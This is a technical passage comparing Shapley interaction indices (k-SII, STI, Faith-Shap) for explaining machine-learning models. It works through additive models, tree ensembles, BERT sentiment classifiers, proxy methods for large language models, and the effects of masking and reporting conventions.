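The remaining error, which is in both versions, is in a passage on computing Faith-Shap quickly, where Tsai and colleagues say that the two example games have order 2. Both games have order 11, because the Möbius coefficient for all eleven people is −11 in the first and about 26 in the second. If they had order 2, the examples could not distinguish between the efficient indices at $k=2$.

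## Tabular models and additive models

Dhamdhere et al. and Tsai et al. based their arguments on games with large interactions among many players. A model trained on a table of real data may have few such interactions. The efficient indices differ only over interactions among more than $k$ features, so how much they disagree about such a model depends on how much of that interaction it contains.

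### Additive models

For one class of models, the answer is clear in advance. A generalized additive model (GAM) predicts by adding up separate functions of single features. A GAM for bike rentals might add a curve for the temperature to a curve for the hour of the day. A GAM of order 2 can also include functions of two features, so the curve for the hour can have one shape on working days and another at weekends. In general, a GAM of order $k$ has the form

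$$f(x)=\sum_{|S|\le k} g_S(x_S),$$

where $g_S$ depends only on the features in $S$.

The functions $g_S$ are not unique. For example, $x_1x_2$ equals $(x_1-1)(x_2-1)+x_1+x_2-1$, which moves part of the product into the single-feature functions. Masking selects one version. The Möbius coefficient $m(S)$, computed at every input, is a function of the features in $S$, and these functions add up to the model. Bordt and von Luxburg call this decomposition the Shapley-GAM. Because marginal masking turns a GAM of order $k$ into a game of order $k$ or lower, k-SII, STI and Faith-Shap of order $k$ all return exactly the Shapley-GAM's functions.

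We can prove this one term at a time. If a term $g$ of the model has at most $k$ features and a group $S$ has more than $k$, some feature $i$ in $S$ is not in $g$. Under marginal masking, revealing $i$ never changes the average of $g$, so the outputs in $m(S)$ cancel in pairs and the coefficient is zero.

In a GAM without interactions, a feature's Shapley value depends only on that feature's own value. Bordt and von Luxburg trained such a model on US census data to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. When they plotted approximate Shapley values for one feature against its values, the points fell almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature. For a model with interactions, the points scatter. Raising $k$ reduces the scatter of the k-SII main effects, because interactions get their own scores.

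### Correlated features

The proof fails under conditional masking if the features are correlated, because revealing $i$ then changes the expected values of the features in $g$. This causes the interaction in the model $x_1+x_2$, which Bordt and von Luxburg calculate to be $-\rho(x_1+x_2)$ for two standard normal features with correlation $\rho$.

With three features, the same effect makes the indices disagree. An example is the model $x_1+x_2+x_3$, where each pair of features has a correlation of 1/2 and the input being explained has all three equal to 1. Revealing one feature raises the expected value of the other two to 1/2 each, so the output is 2. Revealing two raises the expected value of the third to 2/3, so the output is 8/3. The output is 3 with all three revealed and 0 with none. The Möbius coefficients are therefore 2 for each feature, −4/3 for each pair and 1 for the triple.

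| Scores at $k=2$ | Each main effect | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| All efficient indices, marginal masking | 1 | 0 |
| STI, conditional masking | 2 | −1 |
| 2-SII and Faith-Shap, conditional masking | 11/6 | −5/6 |

*InstaSHAP* extends the link between Faith-Shap and additive models to correlated features under conditional masking. It proves that Faith-Shap of order $k$ can settle every hypothesis about a class of models exactly when no model in the class has an interaction of more than $k$ features in the conditional game. Every model that meets this condition is a GAM of order $k$, but with correlated features some GAMs of order $k$, such as the sum of three features above, don't meet it.

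The paper distinguishes synergy, where features have a joint effect beyond their separate effects, from redundancy, where they carry overlapping information. The negative pair scores in the table come from redundancy. Neither Shapley values nor Faith-Shap can separate the two, so an auditor who uses conditional masking can't draw conclusions about the model's formula from an interaction score.

### How much interaction trained models contain

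Bordt and von Luxburg measured interaction in four types of classifier: a GAM without interactions, gradient-boosted trees, a random forest and a k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier, which predicts from the most similar training cases. Two of their four datasets come from the 2016 US census in California, with ten features and more than 130,000 people each. They used one to predict income above \$50,000 and the other for the commuting task. The remaining datasets are German Credit, which they cut from 20 features to ten, and the small Iris flower dataset. Because no dataset had more than ten features, they could evaluate every coalition, at most 1,024 in each case.

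The measure is the average group size, weighted by the absolute value of each group's Möbius coefficient. Without the baseline, it would be $34/16$, or about 2.1, for "The film is not just bad".

The results varied widely between model types. The random forest on the income task relied on very high-order interactions, so its k-SII explanation was still changing after $k=4$. The boosted trees generally fell between the GAM and the most interactive models. Models with more interaction were not reliably more accurate. On the larger datasets, at least one model with interactions usually did slightly better than the GAM, but the kNN classifier tended to do worse despite its very high degree of interaction.

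Bordt and von Luxburg also list individual coefficients for one prediction of the kNN classifier on the commuting task. These are more useful here than an average group size, which doesn't show how far the indices differ because ten features form 968 groups of three or more, and many small coefficients can add up or cancel. The largest single-feature coefficient is 0.25, and the largest pair coefficient is 0.068, for features 2 and 7. The triple of features 0, 2 and 7 has a coefficient of 0.0275. At $k=2$, this triple adds 0.0138 to the score for features 2 and 7 under 2-SII and Faith-Shap, and 0.0092 under STI. The difference, 0.0046, is about 7% of the pair's own coefficient.

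Higher-order coefficients affect the ranking of weak pairs more. Features 3, 4, 5 and 6 have a four-way coefficient of −0.0135, which is larger in magnitude than five of the six pair coefficients within that group. The coefficient for features 3 and 5 is only 0.0055. Adding only this pair's share of the four-way coefficient brings it to about 0.0010 under 2-SII, 0.0015 under Faith-Shap and 0.0033 under STI. These aren't the final scores, because other groups of features shift them further, but the indices could agree about a model's strongest pairs and still rank the weak ones differently.

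Some apparent interaction is also estimation error, because the masked outputs are averages over background data. The coefficient of features 0, 2 and 4 was −0.0274 with 500 background rows and −0.0079 with all 133,549.

Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond TreeSHAP*, found a lower limit on interaction order for one prediction of a gradient-boosted model on German Credit, this time with all 20 features. They computed k-SII up to $k=7$, and the interactions faded at order 5 and were almost absent at orders 6 and 7. They suggest using a chart of these scores to choose the order of the explanation, assuming that interactions weaken as they involve more features. But an explanation of order 5 for 20 features has 21,699 scores. An auditor who wants a readable explanation has to stop at order 2 or 3, where the indices can still disagree.

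### Checking with an additive model

*InstaSHAP* proposes testing whether Shapley explanations are adequate for a dataset by training a GAM and checking whether it matches the black-box model. If a GAM without interactions does as well, ordinary Shapley values should be trustworthy. The same reasoning suggests comparing a GAM of order $k$ with the model before relying on interaction scores of order $k$.

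| Task | Black-box model | GAM without interactions | GAM with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike demand, normalised error | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree cover, accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species in photographs, accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

The paper labels the bike figures $R^2$, but they are errors, so lower is better. On the two tabular tasks, Shapley values alone miss important effects that a GAM with low-order interactions captures. For bikes, the main interaction is between the hour and whether it is a working day. For tree cover, altitude and soil type are partly redundant, because some soils occur only at certain altitudes. On the photographs, even a GAM whose terms cover blocks of three by three image patches performs much worse than the neural network, which suggests that the network uses longer-range or higher-order interactions.

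A failed test is a reasonable warning, although the GAM may be badly trained. A pass is weaker evidence than the paper implies. Under conditional masking, the sum of three correlated features would pass perfectly, yet the indices disagree about it at $k=2$. Equal accuracy also shows only that the data can be predicted without large interactions, and the model being audited may still contain them. Bordt and von Luxburg's kNN classifier, for example, contains a great deal of interaction but would pass the test, because their GAM tended to be more accurate.

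*InstaSHAP* mentions a better version, which trains the GAM to reproduce the black-box model's own predictions. For marginal masking, I would also compare the two models on masked inputs, since these combine feature values that may never occur together in the data.

### Exact scores for tree ensembles

Evaluating every coalition is impractical for most tables with many columns, but the structure of decision trees makes it unnecessary. Muschalik and colleagues use this structure in TreeSHAP-IQ, an algorithm that computes exact interaction scores for tree ensembles.

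Suppose a credit model is a single tree that gives a score of 16 to applicants who pass four successive tests, on income, savings, age and employment, and 0 to everyone else. Half of the training cases that reach each test pass it. The applicant being explained passes all four. When a feature is masked, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that took each one. With all four features masked, the output is $16\times(1/2)^4=1$, and each feature we reveal doubles it.

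In general, revealing feature $j$ multiplies a leaf's contribution by a factor $q_j$. If the input fails one of the leaf's tests on $j$, the factor is zero. Otherwise it undoes the weights for the splits on $j$. The discrete derivative for a group $S$ is then a simple product:

$$\Delta_S v(T)=v(\emptyset)\prod_{j\in T}q_j\prod_{j\in S}(q_j-1).$$

For income and savings, the second product is $(2-1)(2-1)=1$. What remains is to sum the first product over all coalitions of the same size, and a polynomial does this without listing them. The other two features have factors of 2, so the polynomial is

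$$(2+y)^2=4+4y+y^2.$$

Its coefficients, 4, 4 and 1, are the total derivatives with two, one and none of the other features present. To get each index, we multiply these totals by the same weights per coalition as for the spam filter.

| Index, $k=2$ | None, one and two others present | Pair score | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-SII | $\tfrac13\cdot1+\tfrac16\cdot4+\tfrac13\cdot4$ | 2.33 | 0.25 |
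| STI | $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac16\cdot4+\tfrac16\cdot4$ | 1.83 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | $0.3\cdot1+0.2\cdot4+0.3\cdot4$ | 2.30 | 0.30 |

Each index's scores sum to 15, which is the prediction minus the baseline. The pair scores are fairly close, but the STI main effect is four times the 2-SII main effect.

For a real ensemble, the algorithm uses linearity to add up the results from individual leaves and trees. It goes through each tree once and combines the polynomials of leaves that share a branch, so it doesn't repeat work. The amount of computation per explained input grows with the number of leaves, the depth of the tree and, for pairs, the number of features. The algorithm was about 10,000 times as fast as a naive computation on German Credit, which has 20 features, but almost no faster on California housing, which has eight.

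The product formula also limits the order of the game. A feature that isn't on the path to a leaf has a factor of 1, so any group containing it has a derivative of zero at that leaf. An interaction therefore can't include more features than the most distinct features on any one path, however many trees the ensemble has. If no tree is more than two splits deep, k-SII, STI and Faith-Shap must agree at $k=2$. They must also agree under marginal masking, because such an ensemble is a GAM of order 2.

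TreeSHAP-IQ computes SII, k-SII and STI at every order, but Faith-Shap only for groups of size $k$, because the algorithm requires a formula in discrete derivatives and Faith-Shap has one only for that size. At $k=2$, a feature's Faith-Shap main effect can still be calculated as its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair scores, because all efficient indices agree on each feature's total. In the credit example, that is $3.75-3.45=0.30$.

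The scores are exact only for the game defined by the tree's branch weights. Marginal masking is also possible, but it takes more computation as the number of background rows grows.

Muschalik and colleagues plot k-SII and don't compare indices, but one of their examples allows a rough comparison. For 7 p.m. on a non-working day, a model predicts 316 bike rentals against a baseline of 191. With $k=3$, the hour alone scores +111.9, the pair of hour and non-working day scores −59.6, and the triple that adds perceived temperature scores −37.7. If the model has no interactions among more than three features, then at $k=2$ that triple would add −18.8 to the pair's score under 2-SII and Faith-Shap, and −12.6 under STI. The difference of about six rentals is noticeable but wouldn't change how anyone interprets the pair. Other triples could widen or narrow it.

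The benchmark in *shapiq* (2024) measures how closely sampling methods approximate the exact scores of a given index, such as the 3-SII scores for the Adult Census data. A small error means that the estimate is good for that index, but does not show whether another index would give a similar score.

### A causal game

The order of the game can also change when an auditor asks a causal question. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) starts from a causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on its causes, and defines $v(S)$ as the expected outcome when an intervention sets the features in $S$ to their actual values. The paper's exact algorithm uses the fact that many interventions are redundant, and the paper also adapts it to Shapley interaction indices.

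Suppose that family income determines tutoring, tutoring determines an exam result, and the result determines admission. Each variable passes its value on unchanged, the average is 0, and the student has a value of 1 for every variable. Setting any one of the three features to 1 makes the outcome 1, and setting the others adds nothing. The Möbius coefficients are 1 for each feature, −1 for each pair and 1 for the triple. At $k=2$, the score for each pair is −2/3 under STI and −1/2 under 2-SII and Faith-Shap.

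If we instead treat admission as a formula whose only input is the exam result and use marginal masking, every efficient index gives the exam result a score of 1 and everything else 0. The interactions in the causal game reflect a real redundancy between two interventions on the same chain, but they describe the chain of causes, not the admission formula. A difference between these two sets of scores is therefore not evidence that one index is wrong.

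### Splitting the data into regions

Changing the background data so that the game has fewer interactions can also reduce disagreement. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, do this for three methods that score single features: partial dependence plots, Shapley values and permutation importance. They show that these methods can disagree only if the model has interactions. Partial dependence leaves interactions out of a feature's score, Shapley values split each interaction equally among the features involved, and permutation importance gives each of those features the whole interaction.

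Their toy model outputs $x_0$ if $x_1$ is at least 0, and $x_2$ otherwise, with all features spread evenly between −1 and 1. For the input $x_0=0.6$, $x_1=0.5$, $x_2=-0.4$ under marginal masking, $x_1$ has no effect of its own, but it has an interaction of 0.3 with $x_0$ and 0.2 with $x_2$. The three methods therefore score $x_1$ as 0, 0.25 and 0.5.

Laberge and colleagues fit a decision tree that splits the data to make the model as nearly additive as possible within each region. One of their criteria is the squared error that remains after removing all interactions from the model. For the toy model, the tree splits at $x_1=0.02$. In the upper region the model is just $x_0$, so if we draw the background data only from that region, all three methods give 0.6 to $x_0$ and 0 to the other features. They report that on six real datasets, well-chosen regions can increase agreement between explanations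 of random forests and gradient-boosted trees.

Pairwise interactions don't make interaction indices disagree at $k=2$, so the tree should minimise interactions among three or more features. Laberge and colleagues' theory allows this, because the criterion can give pairs no weight. But splitting changes the baseline, so the scores explain how a case differs from others in its region rather than from the whole dataset. Splitting can also hide the feature that defines the region. In the toy example, $x_1$ now scores zero even though it determines which of the other two features the model uses. Laberge and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the tree together with the regional scores.

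## Sentiment classifiers and large language models

Language is a difficult case for interaction indices because a negation or a set phrase can reverse the meaning of the words around it. Tsai and colleagues compared Faith-Shap, STI and SII, with $k = 2$, on a BERT model that reads the first two sentences of an IMDB film review and outputs the probability that the review is positive. The model classifies 82% of test reviews correctly. Masking a word means deleting it from the text.

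They conclude that the three indices capture similar interactions, but that STI and SII don't give single words meaningful scores. Their appendix lists the fifteen largest scores under each index for five reviews, so we can check how similar the interactions are.

### "Never forgot"

One review begins "I have Never forgot this movie" and adds that the film has remained in the writer's life. Its 16 words form 120 pairs, and the model gives it a probability of 0.992. The table shows every pair that appears in at least two of the three lists. The last three rows add each index's largest pair that is missing from the other two lists.

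| Pair | Faith-Shap | STI | SII |
|---|---|---|---|
| never, forgot | 0.818 | 1.077 | 1.166 |
| forgot, it | −0.096 | −0.101 | −0.149 |
| never, life | −0.106 | −0.211 | – |
| forgot, life | – | −0.149 | −0.148 |
| never, it | – | −0.122 | −0.154 |
| have, never | – | −0.110 | −0.164 |
| forgot, in | – | −0.105 | −0.129 |
| my, life | −0.086 | – | – |
| remained, movie | – | −0.177 | – |
| these, life | – | – | −0.194 |

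A dash means that the pair's score is not among the fifteen largest, so its size is at most 0.081 under Faith-Shap, 0.101 under STI and 0.119 under SII.

All three indices rank the pair "never" and "forgot" first, with a score more than five times the size of the next pair's. Under STI and SII the score is above 1, even though the model outputs a probability. This can happen because a discrete derivative combines four outputs. The review is positive as written and may stay positive with both words masked, but masking only "never" changes its meaning to the writer having forgotten the film. If the output were 1 with both words or neither, and 0 with only one of them, the derivative would be 2.

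Below the top pair, the agreement is much weaker. The STI and SII lists share six of their fifteen pairs, compared with about two for lists drawn at random. All six have the same sign in both lists. Apart from "never" and "forgot", the shared pairs appear in almost unrelated orders, with a rank correlation of 0.1 (1 would mean the same order), though five pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion.

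The Faith-Shap list has only four pairs. The other eleven entries are single words, led by "life" at 0.383 and "forgot" at −0.254. "Never" scores −0.163, so "never", "forgot" and their interaction add up to 0.401. These scores describe the phrase sensibly, since each word is negative alone but the two are positive together. Some of the other scores are harder to explain, such as the 0.168 for "and", which is slightly more than "years" gets.

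The fifteen Faith-Shap scores sum to 1.56, which is higher than any possible prediction. If the fit respected efficiency, the 121 unlisted scores must total −0.57 or less. Each is at most 0.081 in absolute value, but their combined effect is large enough that a reader who sees only these fifteen can't add the scores up to the prediction.

The STI and SII lists contain only pairs, so we can't use them to test the claim about single words. That claim rests on the definitions, since STI main effects don't depend on any larger coalition and plain SII isn't efficient. Tsai and colleagues leave out 2-SII here too.

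### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

The scores for "never" and "forgot" are estimates, based on 4,000 samples for Faith-Shap and STI. The formulas from the earlier sections show what properties the model would need to have if these scores were exact.

At $k=2$, each group $T$ that contains both words of a pair and at least one more adds at most $|m(T)|/6$ to the difference between the pair's SII and STI scores. The difference here is 0.089, so the absolute values of these groups' coefficients would have to total at least 0.53, which is quite possible for a 16-word review.

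The difference of 0.348 between SII and Faith-Shap is harder to explain. The two indices treat three-way interactions identically, and each larger group $T$ can separate them by no more than about 6% of its coefficient $m(T)$. To produce the whole gap, the absolute values of the coefficients for groups of four or more words would have to add up to at least 5.8. That is possible even for a model whose output stays between 0 and 1, because positive and negative coefficients can cancel. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that Tsai and colleagues estimate Faith-Shap with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and so pulls the scores towards zero. They estimate STI and SII by averaging derivatives over random orderings, which does not shrink the scores.

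### The other four reviews

The appendix also covers three negative reviews, with the phrases "only good", "headache instead" and "appalling waste" respectively, and a positive review with "blown away". The next table gives the score of each phrase, with two columns for Faith-Shap because its values differ between the main text and the appendix.

| Phrase | Faith-Shap, main text | Faith-Shap, appendix | STI | SII | Pairs shared by the STI and SII lists |
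|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never forgot | 0.818 | 0.818 | 1.077 | 1.166 | 6 |
| only good | −0.375 | −0.243 | −0.450 | −0.280 | 6 |
| headache instead | 0.396 | 0.252 | 0.268 | 0.333 | 4 |
| appalling waste | 0.357 | 0.257 | 0.298 | 0.293 | 5 |
| blown away | 0.283 | 0.293 | 0.345 | 0.318 | 6 |

The signs agree in every row, but a positive score doesn't mean that the phrase makes the model's prediction more positive. "Headache instead" has a positive score in a negative review because the negative effects of its two words overlap. In the appendix, Faith-Shap gives "headache" −0.205 and "instead" −0.321, and the pair's score of 0.252 offsets almost half of their sum.

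The sizes of the scores are less reliable. With the appendix values, Faith-Shap gives the smallest score of the three indices for all five phrases. With the values from the main text, it gives the largest for "headache instead" and "appalling waste". Both sets use 4,000 sampled coalitions and the same Lasso penalty, so a different random sample may explain the difference. For "headache instead", the two Faith-Shap values differ by 0.144, which is more than the 0.065 difference between STI and SII. An auditor couldn't tell from these numbers which index gives higher scores.

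In four of the five reviews, all three indices choose the same strongest pair. In the fifth, SII ranks "appalling waste" second, behind "tried" and "watch" at −0.365. The STI list doesn't include "tried" and "watch", so that pair's STI score is at most 0.124 in size. This could be a real difference between the definitions, but noise is also a plausible cause because of how SII is usually sampled. As Fumagalli and colleagues point out, each random ordering updates only the pairs that happen to be next to each other. In a review of 29 words, that is 28 of 406 pairs.

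There is also at least one labelling error. For the "blown away" review, the SII list includes "was" and "remember" twice, at 0.237 and −0.074, although each word occurs only once in the text.

Across all five reviews, the STI and SII lists share 27 of 75 entries, and every shared pair has the same sign in both. Of the 30 pairs in the Faith-Shap lists, 22 also appear in the STI lists and 21 in the SII lists, again with the same signs. A few of these matches are uncertain because they involve a word that occurs twice in its review.

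The sign agreement is encouraging, but the lists could hardly have shown a reversal. A pair appears in two lists only if both scores are large, so a pair that scores 0.15 under one index and −0.05 under another would drop out of the comparison. Tsai and colleagues also chose the reviews for their interesting interactions rather than at random. Their conclusion about similar interactions holds for one striking phrase per review. In the rest of each list, about two thirds of the entries differ between STI and SII, and the tables don't show how much of this difference is due to sampling error.

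The three indices look more alike when compared with Integrated Hessians, a method outside the Shapley family that scores interactions from the network's second derivatives. For the "never forgot" review, its largest score is for the word "this" paired with itself, and "never" and "forgot" are not in its top fifteen. Tsai and colleagues found that it often gave high scores to such self-interactions and to punctuation marks.

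### Exact scores for short reviews

Exact scores would separate the effect of the definitions from the effect of sampling, and two groups have computed them for sentiment classifiers. Tsai and colleagues ran their BERT model on all 32,768 coalitions of words in each of 50 reviews that were 15 words long. Fumagalli and colleagues' SHAP-IQ study used 50 random reviews of 14 words each. Its model was a publicly available version of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, that rates IMDB reviews from −1 to 1.

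Both groups used the exact scores to test the accuracy of sampling methods. They report, for example, how far an estimate of STI is from exact STI, but they don't compare exact STI with exact SII. The "never forgot" review has 65,536 coalitions, only twice as many as the reviews that Tsai and colleagues evaluated in full, so an exact comparison was feasible for that review too.

It would have cost no further model calls. Fumagalli and colleagues show that every cardinal index can be written as a weighted sum of the same outputs:

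$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S|-|S\cap T|}\;p_{|S|,\,|T|-|S\cap T|}\;\bigl[v(T)-v(\emptyset)\bigr].$$

We can see why by writing out each discrete derivative in the usual sum. Every coalition then appears exactly once, because it splits into members of $S$ and other features in only one way. For a pair, coalitions with both words or neither count positively, and those with only one count negatively. Subtracting $v(\emptyset)$ from every coalition's value doesn't change the result, because the weights sum to zero.

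Once the 16,384 outputs for a 14-word review are stored, switching to another index changes only the weights $p$. At $k=2$, the output for the complete review has a weight in each pair score of 1/13 under SII, 1/35 under Faith-Shap and 1/91 under STI.

The same formula shows a difference between the indices that no amount of sampling would remove. If we add up the scores of all 91 pairs in such a review under SII or STI, the weights of most coalitions cancel, and the total depends only on the model's outputs for the 30 versions of the review with at most one word present or at most one word masked. The other 16,354 outputs can affect only how the index divides that total among the pairs.

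Faith-Shap's weights don't cancel in this way. In a four-word review, for instance, a two-word coalition has a combined weight of −0.2 over the six pairs, compared with 0 under SII and STI. So if a classifier behaves differently on half-masked reviews, the Faith-Shap total can change while the other two stay the same. Fumagalli and colleagues take this as a sign of conceptual differences between the indices, and leave those differences to future work.

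The worked examples use k-SII because their bar charts follow the design that Bordt and von Luxburg made for it. One review calls a film gruesome, then says "But it's not bad" and ends by saying that fans of Hannibal will love it. With $k=3$, the pairs ("is", "not") and ("not", "bad") have high positive scores, as does the triple ("'ll", "love", "this"). At $k=2$, that triple would have no score of its own, and 2-SII and STI would assign different shares of its interaction to its pairs.

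These scores are estimates, because the review has 23 features and more than eight million coalitions. Fumagalli and colleagues also chart the "never forgot" review, with $k$ from 1 to 4, but only under k-SII and without printing the scores. Even with the scores, we couldn't compare their chart directly with the lists for BERT, because they use a different model with a scale twice as wide, and they mask words within the tokenized text instead of deleting them.

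### Longer texts and newer models

BERT dates from 2018 and DistilBERT from 2019, and both studies use them to classify short texts. Neither study measures how far the indices disagree on a current large language model. A 100-word prompt has about $10^{30}$ coalitions, too many to enumerate, so a comparison would have to rely on estimated scores.

Recent methods estimate the game first, so the user can choose the index afterwards. ProxySPEX, a 2025 method for large language models, runs the model on a sample of masked inputs and trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the outputs. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients, which describe a game completely, as Möbius coefficients do. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues object in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) that the time this step takes can grow exponentially with the depth of the trees,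 so ProxySPEX has to discard part of the result. Their method, ProxySHAP, calculates the interaction scores directly from the leaves of the trees.

For example, in "The film is not just bad", the word "just" matters only when "not" and "bad" are both present, so a tree with five leaves reproduces the game exactly. Each leaf requires some words to be present and others to be masked. To score the pair "not" and "bad", we multiply each leaf's output by a weight and add the results.

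| Leaf | Output | Weight under SII, 2-SII and Faith-Shap | Weight under STI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" masked | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "not" present, "bad" masked | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| "bad" present, "not" masked | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| both present, "just" masked | 3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| all three present | −3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Pair score | | 3 | 4 |

For a pair at $k=2$, the weight comes from the density $f$ that each index uses to average derivatives:

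$$(-1)^u\int_0^1 x^a(1-x)^b f(x)\,dx.$$

Here $u$ is the number of words in the pair that the leaf requires to be masked. The leaf also requires $a$ of the words outside the pair to be present and $b$ of them to be masked. If the path to the leaf doesn't test both words of the pair, the leaf's weight is zero.

Thies and colleagues give closed forms for SII, STI, the chaining index, the Banzhaf interaction index, Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap, including the main effects of Faith-Shap. They obtain k-SII from SII by the usual correction. Researchers can therefore compute all of these scores for the same prompt from one fitted ensemble, which would make it fairly easy to compare the indices on a large language model.

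Such a comparison could also make the indices look more alike than they are. As with the tree ensembles for tabular data, k-SII, STI and Faith-Shap must agree at $k=2$ if no path in the proxy's trees tests more than two different words, whatever the language model does. Thies and colleagues also test a simpler proxy, a linear regression with one term for each group of up to $k$ words. That proxy is a game of order $k$ by construction, so the three indices give identical scores for it. The indices would then agree because of the proxy's form, and their disagreement about the language model would come from the part that the proxy missed.

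ProxySHAP can estimate this missing part from the differences between the model's outputs and the proxy's and add the result to the scores. The correction makes the estimates exact once every coalition is in the sample, but for long inputs it can add more error than it removes. An auditor who compares indices on a long prompt should therefore first check how well the proxy predicts masked prompts it wasn't trained on.

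Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets, including some language tasks. Their benchmark compares estimation methods separately for Shapley and Banzhaf interactions but, like the shapiq benchmark, doesn't compare the indices with each other. It divides the squared error of the estimated scores by the sum of the squared exact scores, so that errors are comparable between games with large and small interactions.

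Their most detailed application involving text is to CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption matches an image. The features are pieces of text and patches of the image, about 60 to 72 in total, of which 10 to 30 are text. They use Faith-Banzhaf with $k=2$, following the set-up of an earlier study of CLIP.

Exact scores aren't available for this many features, so Thies and colleagues judge the explanations by how the model responds when they insert or delete features according to the features' scores. On 200 pairs of images and captions, ProxySHAP without the correction gave better explanations for its computing time than ProxySPEX or the earlier study's regression. All three methods estimated Faith-Banzhaf. The same test could be run with a second index, but a better result would show only that its scores order the features more usefully for that test.

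## Differences caused by conventions, masking and sampling

Two explanations of the same prediction can give a pair of features different scores even when both use the same index. The software may lay out the scores differently, use a different $k$, mask features differently or estimate the scores from a sample. An auditor can test for each of these causes, none of which is a disagreement about how the index is defined.

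### Half scores and double counting

The SHAP package reports pair scores called SHAP interaction values. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) proposed them, and *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), the preprint of a 2020 paper by Lundberg and colleagues, gives this definition:

$$\Phi_{ij}=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{2\,(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}v(T).$$

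SHAP interaction values use the SII formula for a pair with an extra 2 in the denominator. The values go into a square matrix with a row and a column for each feature, so every pair has two cells, each holding half of the pair's SII score. The diagonal holds the main effects. Each one is the feature's Shapley value minus the sum of the other cells in its row, which equals the 2-SII main effect.

The table shows what different programs would print for the three-way cross, $x_1+x_2+x_3+c\,x_1x_2x_3$, with $c=12$. The prediction minus the baseline is 15.

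| Printed scores | Each single feature | Each pair | Sum of all entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values with plain SII | 5 | 6 | 33 |
| 2-SII and Faith-Shap | −1 | 6 | 15 |
| SHAP interaction values | −1 | 3, in two cells | 15 |
| STI | 1 | 4 | 15 |

A raw SHAP cell holds half of a pair's SII score, so an auditor who compares it with the STI score can conclude that SII gives the pair less than STI when it actually gives more. The halving can also hide a real disagreement. For a pure interaction of four features, SII gives each pair 1/3 and STI gives 1/6, so the raw SHAP cell matches the STI score.

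An example in the SHAP documentation confirms the halving. The model is $2x_0-3x_1+2x_1x_2$, and each feature has a value of about 0.5 or −0.5, with an average of zero. When all three features are at 0.5, the product term contributes 0.5, which appears in the printed matrix as two cells of 0.25.

Plots usually undo the halving. SHAP's *NHANES I Survival Model*, a tutorial on predicting deaths from health-survey data, explains that the package doubles the off-diagonal values when it plots them. *sv_interaction*, a plotting function in R, does the same. But the tutorial's last chart, a heat map of the strongest interactions, shows sums of the raw cells, so its values are half what the other plots would give, though the ranking of the pairs is the same.

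Readers can identify the convention by comparing two totals with the prediction minus the baseline. If the total of the whole matrix matches, each off-diagonal cell holds half of a pair's score. If the total of the diagonal and the cells on one side of it matches, each off-diagonal cell holds the full score. For the cross, the two totals are 15 and 6. The test is inconclusive only when the pair scores sum to zero, because both totals then match.

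Some matrices also include the baseline output, so their entries should sum to the prediction itself. *Explainable AI for Trees* puts the baseline in a corner cell. XGBoost, a library for boosted trees, adds a row and column called "BIAS" to its matrix, as its test file *test interactions* shows.

The first row of the table has a different problem. Its Shapley values already sum to 15, so the 18 added by the three pair scores is excess. If a report's scores exceed the correct total by the sum of its pair scores, the single-feature scores are uncorrected Shapley values. Here the 2-SII correction changes each Shapley value from 5 to $5-3-3=-1$.

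### Different values of k

The shapiq paper explains the predicted price of a house near San Francisco at two interaction orders. With $k=1$, longitude and latitude both have positive scores. With $k=2$, latitude's individual score disappears and the pair receives a score of its own. The two explanations are consistent, because $k=2$ only separates the pair's interaction from the individual scores that include it at $k=1$.

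Tsai and colleagues want an index to depend on $k$, so that the scores suit the groups an explanation is able to report. But a change from $k=2$ to $k=3$ is easy to miss, because both explanations have a list of pairs. These are the pair scores for the spam filter that needs two of its four words:

| Pair score | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SII | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k-SII | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
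| STI | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

At $k=2$, each pair score includes shares of the −2 that belongs to each group of three words. At $k=3$, those groups have their own scores, so the pair scores of the efficient indices rise.

Suppose one report uses Faith-Shap with $k=2$ and another uses k-SII with $k=3$, and their scores for the same pair are −0.1 and 0.5. The two indices differ by only 0.1 when both use $k=2$ or both use $k=3$, so the other 0.5 of the 0.6 difference comes from the change in $k$.

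Recomputing both explanations with the same $k$ tests whether the difference in $k$ caused the disagreement. If a report doesn't state $k$, the number of scores usually shows it. For example, four features have ten scores at $k=2$ and fourteen at $k=3$. The efficiency sum can't detect the mismatch, because each explanation sums correctly at its own order. It does detect an explanation that is missing its largest groups. The main effects and pairs from k-SII with $k=3$ sum to 3 instead of 1, because the four missing triples total −2.

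### Different masks

Suppose a decision tree outputs 1 for patients who have both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. In the data, half of the patients have a fever, half have a cough and 40% have both. The patient being explained has both. Because there are only two features, every index in this comparison gives the pair its Möbius coefficient at $k=2$, so differences in their definitions cannot make them disagree about the pair.

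| Mask | Neither present | Fever present | Cough present | Both present | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy patient as baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Tree's branch weights | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Conditional | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 |

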